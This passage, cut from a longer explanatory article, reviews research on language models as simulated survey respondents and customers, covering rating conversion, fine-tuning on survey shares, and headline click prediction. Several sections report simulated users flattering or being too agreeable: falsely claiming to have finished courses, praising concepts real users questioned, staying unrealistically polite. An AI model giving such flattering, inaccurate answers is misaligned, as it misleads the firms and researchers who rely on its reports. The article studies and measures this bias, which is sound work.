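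### How much depends on the way of asking

The researchers fine-tuned neither model for the study, so the differences between methods come from how they asked the question and converted the answer. With GPT-4o, changing the method alone moved the mean rating by 0.8 points. Some of what looks like a fixed habit of assistant models can therefore result from making them choose a number. Pew's Opus twins also favoured middle answers, and asking them for free-text answers would show whether the answer format contributed.

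The effect on ranking is less consistent. When the models received only the text of the product description, without the slide, GPT-4o's direct numerical ratings reached 89.6% of the attainable correlation, compared with 82.5% for semantic similarity rating. The conversion reliably improved the shape of the distribution, but a firm that only wants to find its best idea may not always need it. Encouraging the models to use the top of the scale was no substitute for the conversion, since it made the distributions slightly more realistic but the rankings worse.

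The rankings seem to reflect more than general knowledge about shoppers and product types. Maier and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on half the surveys, using five facts about each shopper and three about each product, such as its price tier. The model reached 65% of the attainable correlation on the other half, compared with 88% for GPT-4o with semantic similarity rating.

The method still involves some fitting, because the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand for these same 57 surveys. They acknowledge that the statements might work less well elsewhere. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) suggests this is a serious concern. In its tests, natural-sounding reference statements made the conversion 29 percentage points more accurate than formal ones. Semantic similarity rating gave exactly the right rating in 65 to 77% of 69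 test cases, while language models acting as raters did so in 83 to 87%. The language models' ratings had only about a quarter as much variance, which the study treats as false precision. But semantic similarity rating spreads every answer over several ratings, so its larger variance isn't necessarily more accurate.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of assistant training, because both models had already been through it.

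### Reasons that repeat the sales pitch

Maier and colleagues present the written answers as a further benefit. Human participants often wrote something like "It's good", whereas the simulated shoppers' answers described a product's appeal and raised doubts about it. One answer generated by Gemini said a product sounded expensive and expressed distrust of "all that 'microbiome' talk".

A longer explanation is more useful only if its reasons resemble those of real shoppers. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) checked this with 94 Indian women who rated three sunscreens and explained their ratings. The researchers coded each explanation for seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and feel on the skin. They scored each reason +1 if it favoured buying, −1 if it weighed against buying, and 0 if the woman didn't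 mention it.

The women's own reasons substantially improved predictions of how they rated the products. Reasons that a model generated without seeing the women's answers helped less. They often sounded plausible but repeated claims from the product description instead of identifying why a particular woman would accept or reject the product. The study is small, and its authors work for a company, Kairosity, but it shows a practical risk. A firm whose simulated customers repeat its selling points may conclude that its message has worked and miss the real objection. This matters because a sunscreen that people reject for its price needs a different remedy from one whose protection they doubt.

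### Flattery and other causes of favourable answers

Flattery is only one possible cause of a favourable bias in the answers. Flattery may explain why Nielsen Norman Group's synthetic learner claimed to have finished every course. Real learners gave answers such as "three out of seven" and mentioned job changes, according to the design firm ZURB. Radical Product says that the synthetic users praised concepts that real users questioned, which is the error that should most worry a firm testing its own product.

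The marketing site Agile Brand Guide attributes the claim about the courses to training that rewards agreeable answers. That is plausible, but Radical Product also describes the synthetic users as repeating idealised behaviour from academic literature. A model trained on more text about how people should study than about how they actually study could give the same answer without any tendency to please. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

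*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026), a paper on predicting clicks on news headlines, cites two larger studies that compare simulated people with records of real behaviour. The first, *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), used three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video and shopping platform. Models received a user's profile and history and predicted the user's next action, such as liking a video, buying a product or writing to customer service.

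Real users responded positively less than 10% of the time, and the models overestimated this engagement by 40 to 60%. In customer-service conversations, real users often expressed strong anger or frustration, while simulated users stayed neutral or positive and were more polite. The models also understated the differences between people. Real users differed from one another more than three times as much as they differed from themselves at other times, but for simulated users the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.4. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a "positive average person".

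They attribute the politeness to alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and inoffensive, but they did not test this. Flattery also does not explain the extra likes and clicks well, since nobody in the experiment would have been pleased by them. Whatever the cause, the effect for a firm is much the same, because simulated customers show too much interest and make too few complaints.

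The second study, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Liang Chen, 2026), concerns people who decide not to buy. It uses sales conversations between an AI agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Payment records show who eventually bought. At several points in 374 conversations, a model received the real conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message. A second model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

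| | Eventual non-buyers | Eventual buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that resist, real | 25.1% | 16.0% |
| Messages that resist, simulated | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Messages that consider buying, real | 21.9% | 33.7% |
| Messages that consider buying, simulated | 40.1% | 46.6% |
| Signed error on the scale | +0.40 | +0.09 |

Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?" Simulated non-buyers decided to buy no more often than real ones, so the false interest appeared earlier in the sale. Liang Chen's conclusion that the model reproduced buyers almost exactly is true only of the average. Simulated buyers also considered the purchase too often, but other errors offset this in the signed error.

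Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient reduced the overall signed error from +0.24 to −0.04. But the simulated non-buyers were still slightly too keen (+0.10), and the simulated buyers became too reluctant (−0.19). Liang Chen infers that the model had learned to show disinterest but not which shoppers should show it.

Part of that result has a more innocent explanation. Two parents might have had identical conversations so far, with one about to write "Busy" and disappear and the other about to ask the price and pay. A model that gives each reply half the time would match the pair as a group, but it would look too keen next to the first parent and too reluctant next to the second. Even an excellent simulation would show this pattern, because it has no access to the parents' private intentions. This can't explain the results without the instruction, because those results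 leaned towards interest in both groups. They also held up with a model from DeepSeek, although they come from one service and rely on an LLM judge.

### Checks that a buyer can run

A firm with records of real refusals can repeat Liang Chen's comparison, the only one among these studies to use actual decisions not to pay. The firm should hide the outcomes from the simulation and compare whole groups of customers who had reached the same point. Looking separately at buyers and non-buyers is still useful, as long as the firm doesn't expect the model to identify which customers bought.

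The firm could also include old products, both failures and successes, alongside new ideas and calculate the signed error separately for the failures and the successes. It should choose failures that received little publicity, or the model may draw on training data about what happened to them. The Colgate-Palmolive study is a partial test of this kind, because it compared simulated ratings with human ones for 57 known ideas. But the benchmark was stated intention, and the human means were so close together that the set contained few clear failures. A panel that rated every product about 4 would have passed on its average rating, even though it could not distinguish a failure from a success.

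The firm can test whether simulated shoppers tend to agree with any statement by reversing the wording. Half the panel would be asked if they agree that they would buy the product, and the other half if they agree that they would leave it on the shelf. If 70% agree to the first and 60% to the second, the total is 130%, so at least 30 points of that agreement come from the wording. Real people also tend to agree with survey statements, so the firm should put both versions to a small human sample and check whether the effect is larger in the simulation.

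Varying the survey's stated sponsor is a more direct test for flattery. The firm would show the same product to three panels, telling one that the maker commissioned the survey, another that a competitor did, and the third nothing. The product's brand should stay the same, because shoppers can have good reasons to prefer a brand. If ratings are higher with the maker as sponsor than with no sponsor named, and lower with the competitor, the panels are responding to the sponsor. Maier and colleagues varied the model, the personal details and the format of the product description, but not the stated sponsor or the direction of the question.

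## Models tuned to reproduce survey answers

The Pew and Colgate-Palmolive studies used general assistants without further training, so everything specific to a simulated person had to come from the prompt. Fine-tuning on survey results changes a model's objective to predicting how a group's answers to a question were distributed.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,229 questions from 53 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel, whose members Pew later copied as digital twins. For each question, they used the answers of 22 groups, each defined by a single trait, such as living in the South, earning under $30,000 or being Protestant. The resulting dataset, SubPOP, has about 70,000 entries, each giving the share of one group that chose each answer to one question.

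The prompt states the group's trait and then gives the question with lettered answers. Suh and colleagues took the model's probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token to be the predicted shares of the group choosing each answer. A probability of 0.45 for "B" is a prediction that 45% of Southerners would choose B. Training then moves these probabilities towards the shares found in the survey.

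### Exact matches and matching shares

Suppose a city asks its residents whether to close the main street to cars, and 60% say yes, 30% say no and 10% are undecided. A model that always answers yes would match 60% of residents, while one that answers in the true proportions would match only 46% on average (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Rewarding exact matches would therefore teach the model to always answer yes, and its answers would no longer represent the 40% of residents who said no or were undecided.

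*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's choice between two life stories predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a model can achieve this without any information about the individual, by always picking the more popular life. If 60% of people prefer one of the lives, that model is right 60% of the time, while two random people agree only 52% of the time.

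Suh and colleagues trained on the shares instead. Their loss, the error that training reduces, is the forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. Reverse KL swaps the two and sums qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). With natural logarithms, the main-street question gives these values:

| Model's prediction (yes/no/undecided) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
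|---|---|---|
| 60/30/10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 98/1/1 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 100/0/0 | Infinite | 0.51 |

Forward KL is almost five times as high for the nearly unanimous prediction as for a guess of equal shares, while reverse KL is less than twice as high. Forward KL weights each answer by the share of people who gave it. Thirty per cent said no, but the model gave "no" a probability of 1%, so that answer alone adds 0.3 × log 30, or about 1.02. Reverse KL weights each answer by the model's own probability, so answers with a low predicted probability hardly count.

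Either form reaches zero only when the shares match exactly, and a sufficiently flexible model could achieve that with either one. The direction matters when the model can't match them exactly, because forward KL heavily penalizes dropping a minority, while reverse KL penalizes it fairly lightly.

Training on individual answers can also preserve minority answers, because the logarithmic penalty used in next-word prediction equals, on average, forward KL plus a constant that the model cannot change. The same loss works for other data on how choices were divided, such as clicks on competing headlines.

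### New questions and new groups

Suh and colleagues tested the tuned models on about 500 questions from 14 other Pew surveys, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They scored the predictions by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the human shares. Predicting "very likely" when people said "somewhat likely" therefore counts as a smaller error than predicting "very unlikely".

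| Prediction | Distance, Pew questions | Distance, General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The small tuned model did better than a prompted model ten times its size. Across the four models they tuned, the distance on the Pew questions was 32 to 40% lower than with the best form of prompting. (The abstract gives a maximum of 46%, which the main results do not support.)

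The training target mattered a great deal. When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on each group's most common answer, its distance from the survey results on the Pew questions was 0.163, barely better than with no training. Training it on 100 copies of each question, with answers in the surveyed proportions, reduced the distance to 0.107, almost as low as training on the proportions directly.

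The models also improved for groups missing from the training data. SubPOP has no age groups, yet the distance for adults under 30 fell from 0.185 to 0.096 with Llama-2-7B. To test whether the model had only become better at predicting the average American, Suh and colleagues compared its prediction for one education level with the real answers of the others. The mismatch was larger for levels that were further apart, much as it is between real people, so the tuned model was using the label. The untuned model showed no such pattern.

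The "unseen" groups were new to the model only as labels. People under 30, for example, were in the training data under other labels, such as Southerners, women and Democrats. Tuning helped least for Orthodox Christians and people in the "other" race category, closing 30% and 28% of the gap between prompting and a human resample, compared with an average of 43% for unseen groups. Small samples make the target unreliable for some groups. A resample of the same Orthodox respondents differed from the original by 0.083.

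The test also doesn't show that a tuned model can predict opinion on recent events. Twelve of the 14 Pew test surveys are older than every survey in the training data, so the model was mostly predicting earlier answers from later ones. Pew's own twins had trouble with a war that began weeks before the survey. Results varied by subject. With Llama-2-7B, the distance for a survey on trust in science fell from 0.159 to 0.053, but for one on guns it fell only from 0.191 to 0.145.

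A model that has learned about Black adults and about Republicans may still be wrong about Black Republicans. Suh and colleagues list combined identities and changing opinions as open questions. They recommend the method for pilot tests and survey planning, not for replacing respondents.

More data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B, one of the other tuned models, would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. That is about 80,000 questions if the 22 groups stay the same. Pew runs about 20 surveys a year, and at SubPOP's average of 61 usable questions per survey, it would need more than sixty years to supply the rest.

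### When assistant training helps

Pew's study could not separate the effects of assistant training from everything else about its models. Suh and colleagues made a small comparison that does, by repeating their experiment with the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Before survey tuning, its distance on the Pew questions was 0.308, much worse than giving every answer an equal share, because it put nearly all its probability on one letter. Tuning closed most of the gap, bringing the distance to 0.109, compared with 0.106 for the version without assistant training. A larger difference remained on the General Social Survey, which was unfamiliar to both models, at 0.148 against 0.121.

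The probabilities an assistant assigns to answer letters may be an unfair test of it, because it can often describe how people's answers split even when its own answers fail to reproduce that split. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) therefore asked instruction-tuned models to write out the percentages, and used letter probabilities only for models trained just to predict text. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality questionnaires.

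The SimBench score is based on total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. In its simplest form, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − distance from model to humans / distance from equal shares to humans).

A prediction that matches the survey exactly scores 100, and one that gives every answer an equal share scores 0. On the main-street question, a prediction of 98/1/1 would score about −42. The published scores divide by the average for the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people are evenly split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below zero. These models are old, so the result on instruction tuning is more useful than the ranking.

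Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning. They sorted the questions by entropy, a measure of how evenly people spread over the answers, scaled so that 0 means unanimity and 1 means equal shares. Where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. This gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8 tuning lowered the score. A 90/8/2 split has an entropy of 0.34, so the tuned model would usually predict it better. A 40/35/25 split has an entropy of 0.98, so the original model would usually do better. A 60/30/10 split has an entropy of 0.82, close to the point where the two models perform equally well.

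The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.94 for averages over groups of questions, and single questions will follow the pattern less closely. The two kinds of model also answered in different formats, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of how researchers asked the questions.

A further analysis split the average effect of instruction tuning into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following the task better, and a loss of 1.74 points from less varied predictions. Overall, instruction tuning improved the scores of most of the larger models on this benchmark.

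Hu and colleagues explain the narrowing by the difference between forward and reverse KL divergence. Next-word prediction minimises forward KL, while preference tuning, as usually formulated, is equivalent to minimising reverse KL to a target distribution that favours highly rated answers. Even a model that fitted this target perfectly would not match survey results, because the answers raters prefer need not be common ones.

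Training on human choices did not always produce a better simulator. Centaur, a Llama model tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments, kept more of the variety in answers and improved on the untuned base model. But it scored only 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama.

### Learning how groups differ

A company that has surveyed a few hundred people can simply report their answers instead of tuning a model on them. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) points out that earlier studies rarely compared the two. Huang and colleagues drew small samples from five large European, Chinese and international surveys and treated the full results as the truth. The samples had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.135 from the truth, on a different scale from the distances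 in the SubPOP tests. Tuning Qwen3-4B on the share of the sample that gave each answer lowered the distance to 0.121, but the same method with Llama3-8B gave 0.139, slightly worse than using the samples alone.

Distribution Shift Alignment adds a second stage of training based on how answers differ between groups. Suppose the sample contains only twelve rural women over 60 but plenty of urban ones. The method takes many pairs of groups that differ only in being rural or urban, and estimates how answers typically shift from urban to rural. To do this, it ranks each group's answers and compares those a tenth of the way up, two tenths of the way up, and so on. It then applies the shift to the model's prediction for the urban women and trains the model to move its prediction for the rural women towards the result. This stage adjusts only the smaller group's prediction, because the larger group's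 is already fairly reliable.

The method reduced the average distance to 0.106 for Qwen3-4B and 0.113 for Llama3-8B. Huang and colleagues estimate that it needs 53 to 69% less human data to reach the same accuracy. It also beat ordinary tuning on new questions and new populations, but by smaller margins.

The method assumes that a change in one trait shifts opinion in the same way regardless of a person's other traits. If a university degree made left-wing voters more worried about the climate and right-wing voters less worried, the average shift would be wrong for both groups.

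The paper describes its first stage as the same approach as Suh and colleagues', but the printed loss is different. It is reverse KL, which sums the model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the training share. The second stage also uses reverse KL. The formula may not match the code, and the paper does not compare reverse KL with forward KL.

The difference could matter when samples are small. An opinion that 5% of people hold will be missing from a random group of twelve more than half the time (0.95¹² = 0.54). If nobody in the sample holds it, the loss as printed becomes infinite as soon as the model gives that opinion any probability, so a working version needs some adjustment. Forward KL doesn't have this problem. The low average distances suggest that reverse KL did little harm overall, but they don't measure how well the model reproduced rare opinions.

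### Answers that belong to the same person

A simulation can match the percentage of people who give each answer to every question and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Suppose half of a population is both happy and satisfied with life, and the other half is neither. A simulation could make half the people happy but dissatisfied and the rest satisfied but unhappy, and both percentages would still be correct. Anyone who used it to find people in need of support would conclude that everyone had one of the two problems and nobody had both.

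Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, address this with FR-LLM, which combines two tuned models. One predicts the share of respondents who give each answer, treating each question separately. The other learns from complete questionnaires, answering the questions in random order with its earlier answers in view. It writes 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated person. FR-LLM then adjusts how often it selects each candidate, without editing any individual answer, until the shares match the first model's predictions.

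The table shows how this works for two questions, with invented figures. The target is 50% happy and 50% satisfied.

| | Questions sampled separately | Complete questionnaires | Complete questionnaires, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and satisfied | 25% | 50% | 40% |
| Happy only | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Satisfied only | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Neither | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Happy in total | 50% | 60% | 50% |
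| Satisfied in total | 50% | 60% | 50% |

Reweighting corrects both totals and preserves the link between the answers, as measured by the odds ratio. The ratio is 15 before reweighting (50 × 30 / (10 × 10)) and about 15 afterward, when calculated from the unrounded shares.

The researchers tested FR-LLM on a European questionnaire about personal values and an international one about teachers' confidence. The next table shows how Qwen3.5-9B did on questions from the European questionnaire that were not in its training data. The middle columns use Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The last column gives the average error in Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions.

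| Method | Error on single questions | Error on sets of answers | Error in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.507 |
| Tuned on separate questions | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.363 |
| Tuned to answer in a fixed order | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.084 |
| FR-LLM | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.078 |

Tuning on separate questions got the share of each answer right but left a large error in alpha, which usually lies between 0 and 1. Most of the improvement in coherence comes from the model that learns complete questionnaires, whose error in alpha was already 0.076 before reweighting. Reweighting reduced the error on sets of answers from 0.028 to 0.022 and corrected the single-question shares. FR-LLM had the lowest errors on alpha and on sets of answers in all 12 combinations of survey, model and test, although each tuned model came from a single training run.

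Simulated answers can also be too consistent with one another. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, gave demographic personas to 28 language models and compared their answers on 52 attitude questions with the 2024 General Social Survey. A single underlying dimension explained more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's, and the weaker patterns found among people were missing. A simulation without those patterns will contain too few people whose views don't fit on one line from left to right, such as voters who want both lower taxes and legal abortion.

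The persona's traits also accounted for far more of the link between beliefs in the models than in humans. This extends Suchecki and Florès's finding from two models to a much larger set.

### Flattery and fabrication in tuned models

None of these studies measured flattery or fabrication directly, and their main measures of fit ignore the direction of errors. A model that exactly matched the share of a group giving each answer could not be too favourable about that group overall, but no tuned model did so.

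On SimBench's questionnaires about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often predicted responses less accurately than a baseline that assumed every answer was equally common. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment training makes it harder for models to express views that developers discourage. This would make simulated people more agreeable than real ones, though not necessarily more flattering.

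FR-LLM's commercial test is more relevant to the bias that worried the toothpaste maker. The researchers used simulated answers to choose a price and stock level for small treats, then checked the decision against 97 real respondents. The untuned model overestimated demand so much that about 880 units per 1,000 prospective customers would have gone unsold. FR-LLM avoided the overstock and had the highest estimated profit, although its lead over the model tuned in a fixed order was too small to distinguish from chance. The test used past spending as a proxy for demand, and it does not show why the untuned model overestimated it.

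The SubPOP models predict only what share of a group gives each answer, whereas FR-LLM fills in a complete questionnaire for an invented individual. Making the answers consistent improves the simulated population, but it also makes each respondent more convincing without adding any evidence about a real person.

### Tuning or correcting with scarce human answers

Human answers can also correct a simulation afterwards. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) compared this use with fine-tuning on three questions, one about what people had eaten in the past day and two from Pew's panel. The correction needs a model's predictions for a large population and for a small sample of people who also answered the question. The estimate is

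λ × (mean prediction for the population) + (mean human answer in the sample) − λ × (mean prediction for the sample),

where λ sets how much to trust the model. Suppose that the model predicts a mean rating of 4.2 for the population and 4.3 for the sample, whose members actually gave 3.5. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.2 + 3.5 − 4.3 = 3.4. With λ = 0, it is simply the human mean, 3.5.

Without correction, the simulations missed the true mean by an average of 35 to 86%, depending on the method. (The abstract gives 24 to 86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model.) With 100 human answers and the best λ for each case, the average error was 2.8 to 5.4%.

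The corrected estimates relied mainly on the 100 people's answers, since the best values of λ averaged only 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions. Adding the model made those answers about as informative as answers from 101 to 107 people, and 114 in the best case. Giving the model full weight (λ = 1) made the estimates less precise than using the human sample alone.

The gains from tuning also depended on the question. A model tuned on an earlier day's food diaries had an error of 7.0% before correction, hardly better than the 7.6% from reusing the earlier diaries. A model tuned on SubPOP had an error of 181%, which is like predicting nearly 5,000 calories a day for people who reported an average of 1,766. The diary was a hard test for that model because it asks people to list their food, while SubPOP contains multiple-choice questions.

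But the SubPOP model also missed by 45% and 33% on the two Pew questions. It had learned to predict the answers of groups, while this test had it answer as individuals. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely answers and would turn a perfectly learned 60/30/10 split into about 69/26/5. Neither difference is certain to explain errors of that size. In Verasight's tests of prompted models, accuracy also failed to carry over from one question to another. The set-up that best predicted voting intentions for Congress was the worst at predicting Trump's approval, so success on one known result is a poor reason to skip surveying people on the next question.

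Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers between tuning and correction. The same answers can't serve both purposes, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small. The error was lowest with 200 answers for tuning and 800 for correction. Using 800 for tuning gave the largest gain in precision, but with a higher error and much more uncertainty. The experiment covered only the food survey, and the researchers expect the best split to vary with the data and the number of human answers available.

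A correction for the whole population can still increase the error for part of it. In the food survey, the error fell for six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues examined, but for women it rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The correction also changes only the final estimate, not the simulated answers. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the human answers for fine-tuning if the simulated people will be asked follow-up questions.

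## Models tuned on what readers clicked: the Upworthy headline tests

A model that matched survey answers perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the false "yes" that Dana, the imaginary learner, gave about finishing her course. Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they want or would do, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. Someone may say they dislike sensational headlines and still click on them every day.

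Jung and An trained a language model on readers' clicks on headlines from the US website Upworthy. Their paper is a preprint from November 2026, and both work for the company Sigmine. They used the same model throughout, Qwen3-8B-Base, which has eight billion parameters and no assistant training, and varied only what they trained it to predict.

### How the headline tests worked

Upworthy's editors wrote several headlines for an article, sometimes with different images, and tested them on the site's visitors before deciding how to present it. When someone opened a page on the site, the software chose one version at random, showed it as a link, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 of these tests, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015. The archive covers about 538 million random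 assignments and 8.2 million clicks.

Because the software assigned headlines at random, a difference in clicks between two headlines with the same article and image must come from the wording or from luck, and luck plays a large part. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that the average version in the headline tests got about 54 clicks from 3,569 visitors, a click rate of 1.52%. Two equally good headlines, each expected to get 54 clicks, would differ by ten or more about a third of the time.

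Random assignment also seems to have failed between 25 June 2013 and 10 January 2014. A web cache probably served one version at a time to everyone, so visitors saw different headlines at different times of day. In a later correction, Matias and colleagues reported that this may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. Jung and An left this period out.

The training data came from tests run before October 2014, and the evaluation used later ones. This matches an editor's task of predicting future clicks from past ones. Splitting by date also helps because Upworthy sometimes retested an article and recorded the result as a new test. A random split could have put one version in the training data and the other in the evaluation.

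Jung and An took the two headlines from each later test whose click rates differed most clearly, if the difference was statistically significant. This produced 2,892 pairs. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it prefers the headline with the higher click rate, so guessing scores 50%. About a third of the later tests had no such pair and were left out, so this task is easier than judging every headline an editor might consider. The best model picked the most-clicked headline from all those in a test 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

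### Asking a model and training it

| Predictor | Trained on Upworthy clicks | Correct pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | No | 53.7 |
| Classifier based on word counts | Yes | 69.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got more clicks | No | 72.1 |
| Classifier based on sentence embeddings | Yes | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, count-level objective | Yes | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, pair-level objective | Yes | 86.5 |
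| Qwen3-8B, count-level objective | Yes | 87.4 |

The first row is a weak benchmark, because a model that hasn't been tuned as an assistant has had little training in answering questions. But an instruction-tuned version of the same model, run in a compressed form, scored at most 59.2% on most of the same pairs. Opus 5.5, a far more capable model from Anthropic, did only slightly better than a classifier that learned a weight for each word and two-word phrase.

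More elaborate prompting helped a little. Opus reached 73.7% on a sample of 600 pairs with more reasoning and a majority vote over five answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, another Anthropic model, improved from 62.8% to 71.2% when Jung and An gave it the ten most similar training pairs and their results. Training on the clicks helped much more, even for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

The prompts described Facebook users or people looking at a social media feed, but Matias and colleagues explain that the tests took place on Upworthy's own pages. This error may have put the untrained models at a disadvantage, though the effect was probably small because many visitors had arrived from social media.

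The trained models are unlikely to have succeeded by memorizing the public archive. Given the first half of each of 600 headlines from the later tests, the base model completed only one exactly, and it recalled winning headlines no better than losing ones.

The trained models needed many tests. The pair-level model scored 77.8% when trained on a quarter of the training data, about 1,900 tests, and 84.5% when trained on half. Few publishers have that many randomised tests. Jung and An also did not check whether a model trained on clicks from Upworthy's readers can predict clicks on another site.

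### Separating the headline from the article

The count-level objective uses the number of visitors and clicks for each headline. It predicts the click rate r of a headline h as

r = σ(α + ℓ(h)),

where ℓ(h) is the model's score for the headline and α is the appeal of the article, which has the same value for every headline in a test. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded clicks most probable. A click rate measured on 10,000 visitors therefore has more influence than the same rate measured on 1,000.

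One of the later tests was for an article about Batman and mental illness:

| Headline | Click rate |
|---|---|
| "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." | 1.20% |
| "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" | 0.27% |

The first headline's score must exceed the second's by about 1.5 to fit these two rates. If the article had been twice as popular, with rates of 2.40% and 0.54%, the difference would still be about 1.5, and only α would change.

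Without a separate α for each article, the model could account for an article's popularity only through the words in its headlines. If stories about puppies attract more clicks than stories about tax, it would learn a high score for the word "puppy". It might then rank a clumsy headline that mentions the puppy above a better one that doesn't.

The term also absorbs differences between audiences. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that when an article about a celebrity spread widely, that celebrity's admirers could temporarily make up most of the participants in a test. Jung and An tried to measure the benefit of using separate terms by replacing them with a single shared α, but the training failed, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

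The pair-level objective presents the headlines in a test as lettered options and trains the model to match its probabilities for those options to each headline's share of the summed click rates. It uses forward KL, as Suh and colleagues did with survey answers. This also removes the article's overall appeal, since doubling every click rate leaves the shares unchanged. When click rates are as low as Upworthy's, the two objectives are mathematically almost the same.

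Jung and An pre-registered a test of whether the count-level objective beat the best alternative. It did not pass, because the 95% interval for its 0.9-point lead ran from −0.2 to 2.0, so the two may be equally good. Committing to this test in advance kept the researchers from choosing a more flattering comparison afterward. Pre-registration offers less protection for the comparison between asking and training, since they had seen pilot results before writing the plan and added the formal test of that comparison after writing it. But the 14-point lead over Opus is too large to depend much on such choices.

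### Why the models misjudged question headlines

Both Opus and the untrained 8B model chose the losing Batman headline, while the pair-level model chose the winner. The losing headline ends in a question, and questions were one of the features on which the models' answers differed most clearly from readers' clicks.

Across the 2,892 pairs, headlines with a question mark tended to lose (the correlation between having one and winning was −0.17). The untrained 8B model tended to prefer them (+0.08), and still did when asked which headline got more clicks instead of which it would click. Opus tended to avoid them, but less strongly than readers did (−0.07). A version of the 8B model trained to pick the winner of each pair matched the readers' correlation of −0.17 when Jung and An asked it the original question, "Which headline would you click on?"

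The 8B model had no assistant training, so such training can't explain its preference for questions. The model may have learned the preference from advice to writers, which often recommends questions to engage readers, but nobody has tested this.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, found a similar error in a different model. They used 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. The question headlines had a click rate about 0.12 percentage points lower, a substantial difference when the average is around 1.5%. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, predicted a drop of only 0.045 points. Correcting its predictions with real click data brought the estimate to 0.08 points, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

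Neither study shows that the question mark itself puts readers off. Upworthy randomly assigned visitors to headlines, but its editors decided which headlines to phrase as questions, and those headlines also differed in other ways. The winning Batman headline leaves out the superhero's name, which may have made people curious. It is also written in the first person, and first-person headlines tended to win.

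Jung and An chose the Batman pair by requiring that both untrained models be wrong, that the trained one be right, and that only the losing headline contain a question mark. The pair is a clear illustration, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

Questions also explain only part of the gap between asking a model and training one on clicks, because only a quarter of the pairs (725) include a question headline. When Jung and An removed every question headline from the training data, the embedding classifier's accuracy on those 725 pairs fell by only 0.6 points. A version of the 8B model trained to directly estimate click rates lost no accuracy. Training on clicks must therefore teach a model more than to avoid questions.

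The paper describes the untrained model's preference for question headlines as a stated-preference cue. But Jung and An compared a model's answers with people's clicks and did not survey any readers, so we don't know whether people would also say they prefer question headlines.

### Likes, news clicks and watch time

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other kinds of behaviour, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the untrained model. The table gives one result for each kind.

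| Behaviour | Information given to the model | Sonnet, asked (%) | 8B model, trained (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
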